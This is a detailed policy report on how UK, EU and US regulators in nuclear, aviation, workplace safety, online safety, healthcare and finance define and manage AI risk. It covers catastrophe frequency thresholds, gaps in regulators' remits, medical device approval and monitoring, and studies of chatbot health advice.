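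In February 2024 UK ministers wrote to 13 regulators asking them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology encouraged each one to describe the steps it was taking, analyse the AI risks in its sector, compare the skills it had with those it needed, and set out its work for the next 12 months. The government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024), published on 1 May, collected the 13 replies. The Civil Aviation Authority was not among the 13 and published its strategy that November.

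### What regulators named as AI risks

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has five purposes, which cover the safety and security of nuclear sites, ordinary health and safety at those sites, and the safeguarding and transport of nuclear material. In its plan, ONR (2024) treated AI risk as the chance that an AI system would fail at a task that one of those purposes depended on. It combined the principles of safety and transparency, because a site operator cannot credibly claim that a system is safe without being able to explain how it works. It largely set fairness aside because it did not expect that AI in nuclear safety or security functions could discriminate against people or breach consumer law, though it promised to keep monitoring this.

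HSE made a similar selection. Whittaker, in *Regulating AI*, lists safety, transparency and accountability as the principles HSE considers key, leaving out fairness and contestability. HSE wants AI risk to become familiar enough that employers manage it like any other risk. It later reviewed about 250 uses of AI in the industries it regulates. According to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, they fell into four areas: maintenance, safety management, control of equipment and plant, and the monitoring of workers and workplaces.

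Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting and online safety, and its list of risks is quite different. Ofcom (2024) named three main ones. The first was synthetic media, such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, false news and scam calls in a relative's voice. The second was personalisation, which can expose users to harmful content or make some customers pay more than others. The third was security and resilience, which included AI that helps attackers write malware or find weak points in a network, a danger the frontier labs also track. It also included badly written AI-generated code that uses so much bandwidth that it causes an outage. wired-gov's *Ofcom’s Strategic Approach to AI, 2025/26* reports that Ofcom still considered these the most relevant risks a year later.

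Ofgem, the energy regulator, was the most explicit about where its definition came from. In *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), the guidance that followed its 2024 plan, Ofgem says its approach is to "identify and mitigate risks to our objectives", including risks from energy companies' use of AI and the harm this could do to consumers and the sector. On this approach, a use of AI that harms somebody without affecting Ofgem's objectives is not an AI risk for Ofgem.

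Ministers had asked these regulators about their own sectors, so it would be unfair to read their silence on, say, engineered pandemics as a judgement that the danger is small.

### Catastrophe as a number

Some sectors defined catastrophe long before AI labs did, and set limits on how often it could be expected to happen. In aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that would normally kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. European and American guidance for certifying large aeroplanes limits each such failure to about once in a billion flight hours.

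The limit comes from accident records and a rough assumption. Historically, serious accidents with operational or airframe causes happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. The authorities assumed that an airliner has around 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

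(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

Flight tests cannot confirm such a rate. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without one, or over 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of components and backups, and they must design the aircraft so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

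Authorities require a stricter development process for conventional software when a fault could do more damage. They do not assign the software a failure rate, because it does not wear out and its faults are mistakes in design. For the most critical software, developers have to trace the code to written requirements and test it against them.

HSE's 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats a worker's risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000 a year. For a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below about 1 in a million, HSE generally asks for no further reduction. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the people who create it have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's statement on AI relies on that duty and gives no separate figure for AI.

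Under the 2001 guidance, an accident that kills 50 or more people is also intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. ONR's assessment principles are stricter. They say that an accident at a nuclear site that causes 100 or more deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and ideally no more than once in 10 million years.

California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at around 50 people, but neither it nor OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths includes a frequency. The labs' capability thresholds describe what a model could do or help someone do, not how often anyone would succeed. There is good reason for the difference, since aviation has decades of accident records and no lab has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate. A rate based on guesses could also give false comfort. Still, without a frequency, it is hard to say how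 much risk a lab has accepted when it decides that its safeguards are sufficient.

### AI in aircraft and nuclear plants

Machine learning fits poorly with the way aviation authorities approve software. In a 2026 paper, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, says that developers may not be able to describe a trained system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, as they do with conventional software. The behaviour depends heavily on data and can change with operating conditions or after an update. Pilots and controllers may also trust the system too much or too little. EASA still says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

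EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but only systems that learn from data by supervised or unsupervised methods, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA left generative AI, the main product of the frontier labs, for a later extension. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation, Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*. Separate draft guidance from EASA covers future advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

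The UK's aviation regulator sees two main problems: assuring that AI software will behave safely in every situation it may meet, and assuring that people will still do their part well once AI does some of their tasks (CAA, 2024). For example, a pilot who supervises a system for years may lose the skill to take over from it.

For the software problem, the CAA distinguishes frozen models from models that learn online. Engineers can retrain a frozen model offline, but it does not change in service, so its behaviour is predictable under certain conditions. A model that learns online keeps changing in service, so the system in the air may differ from the one engineers tested. The CAA thinks the industry is right to concentrate on frozen models for now, but admits that the methods for establishing trust are not yet mature for most uses of AI in aerospace.

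The CAA is unlikely to certify an AI model directly. It expects to assess the software system that contains the model and the function that system is meant to perform. Excellent test results for a general-purpose model could therefore be of little use to the CAA, because it would want to know what happens when the model gives a wrong answer in a particular cockpit and what stops that answer from causing a crash.

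ONR reasons in much the same way. If an AI system runs alongside conventional protection that can control the risk by itself, the operator need only show that an AI failure could not make anything unsafe. An AI system that performed a critical safety function would need a far fuller explanation. ONR also expects operators to use the methods they already apply to other technology, such as several layers of defence and an independent backup. In April 2024, no civil nuclear site in the UK was using AI for a critical safety or security function.

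ONR has since tested its approach in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through a new technology together before anyone deploys it. Over seven months, more than 20 people from ten organisations, including Sellafield and the company building Hinkley Point C, examined two uses of AI that classify images or video for tasks such as inspection and monitoring. ONR (2026) concluded that the UK's outcome-focused rules are well suited to AI, and that the safety of any application depends on its design and implementation. ONR stressed that these findings came from discussions and were not a formal regulatory position. Image classifiers are also a fairly easy case, because each has one task and engineers can check its answers against labelled pictures. The findings are therefore weak evidence about a language model that an operator might consult on almost anything.

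HSE also works on major accidents and already shares some of that work with AISI. AISI supports HSE's research on AI in process safety, which deals with sites where a fault can cause an explosion or a toxic release.

### One error in a million

An error rate that looks small can cause a great deal of harm when a product is widely used. Suppose one query in a million leads to a harmful error, meaning that a person acts on a wrong answer and suffers for it. A specialist tool that gets 1,000 queries a day would cause one such error in 1,000 days, or a little under three years. A general-purpose model with the same error rate that answers 100 million queries a day would cause 100 errors a day, or 36,500 a year.

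HSE's limits help show what this means for one person. Suppose each user sends ten queries a day, so the model has ten million users, and one in 100 harmful errors is fatal.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One user's queries in a year | 10 × 365 | 3,650 |
| One user's annual risk of a harmful error | 3,650 ÷ 1,000,000 | About 1 in 270 |
| One user's annual risk of death | 1 in 270 ÷ 100 | About 1 in 27,000 |
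| Deaths among all users in a year | 36,500 ÷ 100 | 365 |

A risk of 1 in 27,000 is below HSE's limit for the public, so it could be tolerable if the developer had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. That risk would still mean about one death a day. No single event would kill 50 people, so the deaths would not meet HSE's test for a disaster or California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

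These rates are invented, and the true ones could be much lower or higher. The result scales directly with them, so one harmful error in ten million uses would mean ten a day. The calculation also leaves out any good the model does, which a medicines regulator would want to weigh. A patient who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot might otherwise have had no advice, or worse advice from a friend.

It is unclear which regulator would notice the total. Suppose that of the day's 100 errors, 30 concern medicines, 20 money, 10 repairs at work and 40 other subjects. The MHRA might hear about a few of the medicine errors. The FCA deals with authorised financial firms, and the developer may not be one. HSE would look at what the employer did about the repairs. Even if each regulator investigated every report it received, it would see only a handful of separate incidents and have no particular reason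 to add them to another regulator's.

Some UK bodies work across the economy, but each covers one type of harm. The ICO covers misuse of personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers unfair competition and breaches of consumer law. DSIT set up a team in 2024 to monitor AI risks across sectors, including those that fall between regulators, and planned a register of these risks. That team comes closest to being responsible for assessing total harm across sectors, but its function is to advise and coordinate, not to order a developer to change a model. The EU's concept of systemic risk might also cover total harm.

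The developer has the best data. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million uses without an error. This model would handle that many in 43 minutes. Aviation engineers could never get so much experience so quickly. But unlike a crash, a wrong answer usually isn't obvious, so somebody would have to check the answers or find out what happened to the users.

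### Where the chain breaks

The company that develops an AI model is often outside regulators' remits. DSIT illustrates this with a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The supplier built the tool on a foundation model (a general model that others adapt for their own products) that a foreign company had trained on biased data. A good candidate is turned down and brings a discrimination claim. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable and, in limited circumstances, the tool's supplier. The foreign company may be best able to correct the bias, but it is the hardest to hold liable under equality law.

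DSIT pointed out that the ICO and the CMA can enforce their laws against AI developers as well as the firms that use AI, and that the MHRA can have unsafe medical devices taken off the market. But it concluded that general-purpose systems do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that regulating by context could miss significant risks and leave the systems' developers unaccountable. In the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, Markus Anderljung of GovAI welcomed DSIT's acknowledgement of a regulatory gap around the most compute-intensive systems. DSIT made a case for binding requirements on their developers but was not ready to legislate.

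Ofcom's mandate also leaves out some chatbots. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers pornography, search services, and services on which users share content with each other. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is outside the Act if it interacts only with its own user, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Many chatbots now search the web, which may bring them under the Act, so whether a chatbot is covered depends partly on its features and not on how dangerous it is.

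In early 2026 Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexualised images that people had made with its chatbot, Grok. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that Ofcom could do so because Grok was built into X; a standalone chatbot might have been entirely beyond its enforcement powers. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* reports that, even then, Ofcom acknowledged it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok's "nudification tool".

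Parliament responded quickly. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026 and prepared the way for rules on illegal content to cover AI chatbots (MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) summarises its final text). In June, Ofcom was still preparing for the secondary legislation needed to give it the new powers. The episode suggests that a regulator's remit can change within months when a harm is visible and shocking. The change is narrow, though. The new rules would probably not cover wrong advice about a tablet, because such advice is not illegal content.

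A second weakness is that most of the triggers in the chain need a product, a user or an incident, and some dangers arise before any of these exists. Aviation and nuclear regulators do act in advance, but on the aircraft or the plant. When Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, Ofcom (2026) worked with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to brief the companies it regulates on what such models meant for their security. Ofcom had powers over the telecoms networks that an attacker might target, but not over whether Anthropic should release the model. Ofcom says it intervenes where it has "a specific statutory duty" and markets alone cannot achieve the goal.

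Harms that cross sectors are also easy to miss. DSIT gives the example of a biased model that both a health service and a recruiter use. Patients and job applicants would suffer from the same flaw but complain to different bodies under different laws. Each body could correct the product it regulates without learning that the fault was in the underlying model, and the developer might keep selling that model to a third industry.

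Even within their remit, regulators need people who understand the technology. In 2024 DSIT found that some had the right expertise and others were less prepared, and it offered them £10 million to share. Thomas and Krook, in *What does the government’s white paper consultation response mean for UK AI*, considered the money an acknowledgement of the gap but not enough to fill it. Ofcom is one of the better-equipped regulators, with over 100 technology experts in 2025, 60 of whom focused on AI. ONR has a small team of specialist inspectors and won a £260,000 grant to develop its AI capability, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*. The CAA does not plan to review aviation rules systematically and propose new ones until 2026 to 2028.

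## Health regulators and AI as a medical product

Device regulators start from the maker's stated purpose for a product, and most of what they can later demand depends on it. For example, an AI tool might read a patient's blood tests and medication list and recommend a dose of each drug to suit the patient's kidney function. Its maker could sell it to hospital pharmacists, sell it to patients, or build the same ability into a general chatbot and make no medical claim. The law would treat these three cases very differently, even if the answers were identical.

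### Purpose and risk class

In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover products that their makers intend for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The MHRA judges the intended purpose from the product's labelling, instructions and promotional material. A dosing tool would count as a device if its maker sold it for such a purpose, whether to pharmacists or to patients.

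People from companies, the NHS and regulators found other products harder to classify at the MHRA's February 2026 workshop. They saw advice to walk 10,000 steps a day as ordinary lifestyle advice, but possibly as medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They thought a chatbot that tells a user "You have this disease" was probably working as a device, while "You may have this disease" left the decision to the user. A language model can switch between those phrasings from one answer to the next, so wording seems an unreliable way to decide whether it is legally a device.

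A device's purpose also determines its risk class, from Class I (the lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. The class determines how much evidence the maker needs and who checks it. British classification rules have historically focused on physical harm, and the class of a piece of software depends heavily on whether it allows "direct diagnosis". The dose tool recommends treatment without diagnosing anything, so it might stay in Class I, although a bad recommendation could put someone in hospital. Workshop participants could not tell from the rules whether telling users they are anaemic is a direct diagnosis, or how that differs from telling them their iron is low.

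The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Its rules let it infer what a maker intends a product to do from the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, as well as from written claims.

### Why benefit counts

Under FDA regulations, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The MHRA's phrase "acceptably safe" expresses much the same idea. A regulator that allowed no harm at all would have to ban surgery and X-rays, which would harm patients who need them.

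In an invented example, the dose tool checks 1,000 prescriptions, 50 of which have a dose that is wrong for the patient's kidneys. The tool flags 40 of these, along with 30 doses that were right. A pharmacist who checks every alarm prevents 40 errors and makes 30 unnecessary checks. If patients act on the alarms by themselves, they still correct 40 doses, but 30 of them change a dose that suited them. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, but a regulator could reasonably approve it for pharmacists and refuse it for patients.

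Frontier labs also weigh benefits, but for a model with many uses, whereas a device maker has to prove a benefit for one use.

### Evidence and approval

British manufacturers must produce documented evidence that a device meets the legal requirements for its intended use, according to the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. They can then declare that low-risk devices comply. Independent organisations called approved bodies assess medium- and high-risk devices, as Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains. The MHRA therefore does not examine most devices itself before they go on sale.

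The FDA reviews devices itself, except for the many low-risk types that are exempt. Most AI devices on the American market were cleared through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

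Under the FDA's 510(k) process, "safe" in practice means about as safe and effective as an older product, and makers often don't need a new trial to show it. This is reasonable for a program that looks for strokes on brain scans when several similar ones are already on the market. It works much less well for a language model that answers open-ended questions, because there may be no earlier product to compare it with.

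| Step | What "safe" means at this step | MHRA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The maker has stated a use that others can judge | Labelling, instructions and promotion | The same, plus design and circumstances of distribution |
| Risk class | The checks match the harm the device could do | I, IIa, IIb or III | I, II or III |
| Evidence | Benefits outweigh risks in the stated use | Documents for the maker's file or an approved body | Scientific evidence, often a comparison with an older device |
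| Authorisation | Someone accountable vouches for the evidence | The maker in Class I, an approved body above it | Mostly the FDA |
| Updates | The new version keeps that balance | Draft guidance promised by December 2026 | Change plans that the FDA approves in advance |
| After sale | Harm in real use stays within what the evidence predicted | Stronger surveillance rules since June 2025 | Compulsory reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |

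### Permission to change

A maker that significantly changes a medical device in the US must normally make a new submission to the FDA. This requirement suits an infusion pump better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA the power to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

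A plan has three parts. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For the dose tool, the maker might plan to retrain the model twice a year on records from new hospitals. It would specify which records to hold back for testing, how accurate each version must be for patients with severe kidney failure, and what it would do if a version fell short. It would not have to ask the FDA again before releasing a version that passed. It could not use the plan to start selling a pharmacists' tool to patients, because that would change the intended use.

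Such plans depend on the maker controlling the model in its device. A company that builds a device on a frontier lab's general-purpose model may lack that control, since the lab decides when to retire one version and offer the next. The company would have to test a replacement whose training it knew little about, perhaps at short notice.

The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for change plans in October 2023, but British law has been slower to accommodate them. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that the current framework does not easily allow the regular updates that keep a model working well, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA has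 promised draft guidance by December 2026.

### After the sale

Since June 2025, makers of devices in Great Britain have had to follow stronger rules on post-market surveillance. They must actively look for problems and report serious incidents to the MHRA. American makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA.

Incident reports are better at catching broken parts than slightly less accurate answers. If a hospital changes how it records kidney function, a dosing tool may start making more mistakes without visibly failing. Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted makers to monitor the model, the instructions it receives and patients' outcomes together, and to read customer reviews for signs of unintended use.

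Ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, shows how much surveillance depends on the earlier steps. The MHRA does not regulate products meant solely for transcribing, summarising, drafting letters or suggesting codes for a clinician to review, HTN reports. TORTUS, which goes further by extracting and structuring clinical information, is on the market as a self-declared Class I device. Yet a summary that leaves out a drug allergy can injure a patient whether or not the MHRA regulates the software. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, has opened an investigation into the technology's use in hospitals because its safety implications are not fully understood (HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026)).

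### The FDA's January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, both of which left more software outside its active oversight. The first concerns clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide what to do. Since 2016 US law has excluded such software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors;
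- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about a patient;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly and generally considered software a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2026 revision, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

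If the dose tool showed pharmacists the kidney results and the dosing rule behind each recommendation, it might now reach hospitals without FDA review. A version for patients would not qualify for this exclusion, which covers only software for healthcare professionals.

The policy depends on professionals actually checking. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that keeping a "human in the loop" can become superficial. A person may remain responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made. A busy pharmacist who has seen the tool get 200 doses right may well not look up the rule for the next one.

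The second document covers general wellness products, which support a healthy lifestyle and carry little risk. In July 2025 the FDA had sent a warning letter to Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. The agency argued that such estimates were inherently linked to diagnosing high blood pressure. Under the new guidance, a non-invasive wearable that estimates blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose can count as a wellness product if its maker meets certain conditions and makes no claims about disease. Marty Makary, who led the FDA at the time, presented the changes as a way for companies to offer purely informational software without FDA regulation.

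### Advisers on AI therapists

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but no mental health device that used generative AI.

The FDA asked its advisers to assess a hypothetical prescription-only product, a language model that talks like a therapist to adults with major depression. It then asked them to consider variations, such as selling the product without a prescription, extending it to other conditions or offering it to children. Each variation removed a safeguard or added more vulnerable users. When the product is prescribed, a clinician has at least made the diagnosis and can notice if the patient gets worse. Someone who buys it without a prescription may have the wrong diagnosis, or an illness such as bipolar disorder that needs different treatment.

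The committee discussed what evidence such a product would need, how it should respond to suicidal users, when a human should take over and how its maker should monitor it after launch. Advisers saw some promise because many people with depression cannot find a therapist, but they were wary of products that worked without a clinician.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure suggests that far more people in crisis were already talking to a general chatbot than any prescription product was likely to reach soon, though it does not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse.

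### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA's health commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its members included doctors, academics and health technology experts, and experts from firms such as Google and Microsoft were also due to take part, according to the MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. The commission received 761 responses to a call for evidence, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). It also drew on workshops in which 78 members of the public ranked accuracy as their top priority.

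The commission concluded that one approval before sale was not enough for products that can change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to the next. It recommended staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, probably by healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for it. Its maker would collect evidence during this stage, then apply for fuller authorisation.

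Staged authorisation changes what "safe" means when a product first reaches patients. The regulator would accept more uncertainty about the device in return for tighter control over where and how people use it. Patients would get promising tools sooner, but some would be among the first exposed to any faults. The arrangement seems easiest to defend if patients know about this risk, and the commission recommended a proportionate approach to telling them when AI is part of their care.

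Monitoring would then continue throughout a device's working life. HTN reports that the commission wants makers to publish or share performance data more regularly and have a clear way to report when a device is performing worse. It also wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report problems with medicines and devices. The public would be able to search for a device's safety record, including any adverse incidents.

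The commission found that many AI products are self-declared Class I devices, which leaves their risks and benefits poorly understood, and thought some needed more oversight before use. It recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including the power to fine makers that break the law. It also wanted contracts between makers and healthcare providers to set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once a product is in use.

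The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance alone does not change the law. The first steps are the draft guidance on updates, a 2027 consultation on which AI products count as devices and how they should be classified, and a third phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's testing programme for AI devices. The new phase will focus on monitoring devices after they are sold, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a member of the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

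As described in the MHRA's announcement and HTN's detailed account, the recommendations affect general-purpose models only indirectly. An updated definition of a medical device would clarify when software falls under the regulations and could cover some chatbots, depending on how ministers write it. Participants in the MHRA's workshop had wanted a ban on medical advice from unregulated models, but neither account mentions one.

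Neither account mentions catastrophic risk. The commission's brief was healthcare, and none of the measures the accounts describe depends on whether a model has crossed a lab's threshold for biological weapons. A device on L-plates might still run on such a model, and the model's developer would deal with that danger under its own framework.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is already trying a form of staged permission. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (October 2026). Nolla says this is a first for the US. The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common chronic-condition medications, but those renewals rely on a doctor's original decision to prescribe.

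Oversight becomes lighter as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the patient may already be using the cream by the time the physician notices the error, so the review mainly limits the harm and reveals faults in the system. In the third, a physician sees only a sample of the decisions and has to infer from it how the rest are going.

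A few hundred patients are too few to reliably detect rare errors. If physicians find no harmful error among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, that limit falls to about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 5,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing among those 500.

That may be acceptable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and most mistakes would irritate the skin or fail to clear the acne. Some mistakes still matter, since doctors advise against certain acne creams during pregnancy. Evidence from the same 500 patients would be much weaker support for letting an AI start someone on a blood thinner, where a single wrong dose can kill.

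Utah's permission concerns state law on prescribing. The FDA decides under federal law whether the software is also a medical device. The exclusion for decision support is unlikely to apply in the later stages, because no professional reviews each recommendation before the patient receives it.

### Chatbots without a medical purpose

A company that states no medical purpose for its chatbot can largely avoid medical device law, however many people use it for medical advice. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week. That month it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps, and said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

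The exemption also affects companies that comply with the device rules. Participants at the MHRA workshop considered a regulated health chatbot that blocks questions outside its approved use, which they thought it should do. Some users would get frustrated and switch to a general-purpose model without such blocks. Strict rules for devices could therefore push patients toward products that nobody has assessed for medical use.

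One answer, which workshop participants favoured, is to judge products by what they do. Participants also suggested that makers of non-medical products could publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why their product is not a medical device and how they keep it from becoming one, though the MHRA could not enforce it. The FDA might not need a new definition, because it can infer intention from design and circumstances, but its January guidance moved towards lighter regulation.

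Some American states regulate health AI through laws that apply whether or not a product is a medical device. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000. Since January 2026 California has prohibited AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, though its law does not cover the quality of the advice.

In January 2024, the World Health Organization issued guidance on large multimodal models, which are general-purpose models that can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve these models for use in health care. It also recommends compulsory independent audits after release for models deployed on a large scale.

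Developers reply that health information does a lot of good and that people often have no better source. In a January 2026 report, *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, OpenAI said that about seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT happened outside normal clinic hours. The British technology trade body techUK asked the MHRA to clarify its classifications so that general AI would not unintentionally be treated as a medical device.

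General chatbots are difficult to regulate as medical devices because device law requires evidence about a stated use, and nobody can run trials for everything that people might ask. If regulators treated every such chatbot as a device, developers might simply block health questions. A separate health feature that reads medical records is a more promising target for regulation. It has a recognisable purpose and set of users, and a regulator could ask for evidence about both without regulating the rest of the chatbot.

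### Evidence of harm and benefit

Much of the evidence of harm still consists of single cases, like the eight reports to France's medicines regulator. In 2025 three doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about alternatives to chloride and then replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors could not see his conversation, so they do not know exactly what ChatGPT told him.

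A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), shows why a model's own test scores can mislead. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used their usual methods at home. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but testing a model without users would still miss this kind of problem.

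ChatGPT Health, a newer product, also did badly on emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it written cases in which doctors had agreed how urgently the patient needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the doctors had. The cases were constructed, so the study does not measure how many real patients stayed at home when they should have gone to hospital.

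The best results come from systems with a narrower purpose and human supervision. Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, and tested it in a 2025 trial. The 210 participants, adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, either used it for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Symptoms among users with depression fell by 51% on average, significantly more than on the waiting list. Staff read the messages and stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer, such as medical advice. A waiting list is a weak comparison because it cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having something to talk to.

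In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health studied 39,849 patient visits in 2025. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes and warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards.

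## Financial regulators on consumer harm and shared dependence

Medical device regulators mostly judge one product at a time. Financial regulators also have to consider what happens when many firms rely on the same product, because financial regulation has two kinds of mandate. Conduct regulators check whether firms treat their customers fairly, while prudential and stability regulators assess whether a firm or the whole financial system could fail.

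In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates conduct. Within the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises individual banks and insurers to limit the risk that they fail, and the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for threats to the whole system. The FCA and the PRA rely mainly on rules that apply to any technology. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named executives are personally accountable for the parts of a firm they run.

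### Bad advice, unfair credit and model risk

Suppose someone with £5,000 in savings and £4,000 of credit card debt at 24% interest asks a chatbot where to invest the savings. The person does not mention the debt, and the chatbot does not ask. It suggests a cheap share fund and describes it accurately. The advice is still unsuitable, because the debt costs about £960 a year in interest, more than the fund is likely to earn. A regulated adviser would have to ask about debts before recommending an investment. A customer who got bad advice from the adviser could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but a chatbot's user usually cannot.

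Credit decisions can go wrong less visibly. A lender might remove every mention of ethnicity from its past loan data before training a model on it. But if the data still includes postcodes, and people from one ethnic group live mostly in certain postcodes, the model can give them lower scores. An applicant with a good record may then be refused or charged a higher interest rate. If the lender cannot reconstruct how the model reached its score, the applicant has nothing specific to challenge, and the lender cannot show that it treated similar people alike.

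Model risk is the chance that a firm loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or people misuse it. For example, a bank approves a credit model after testing it on five years of data. Interest rates then rise, and borrowers who used to repay start to miss payments. The model still scores such people as safe, so the bank keeps lending to them, and nobody notices until the arrears build up months later. The FCA would worry about the customers who cannot repay, and the PRA about the bank's losses.

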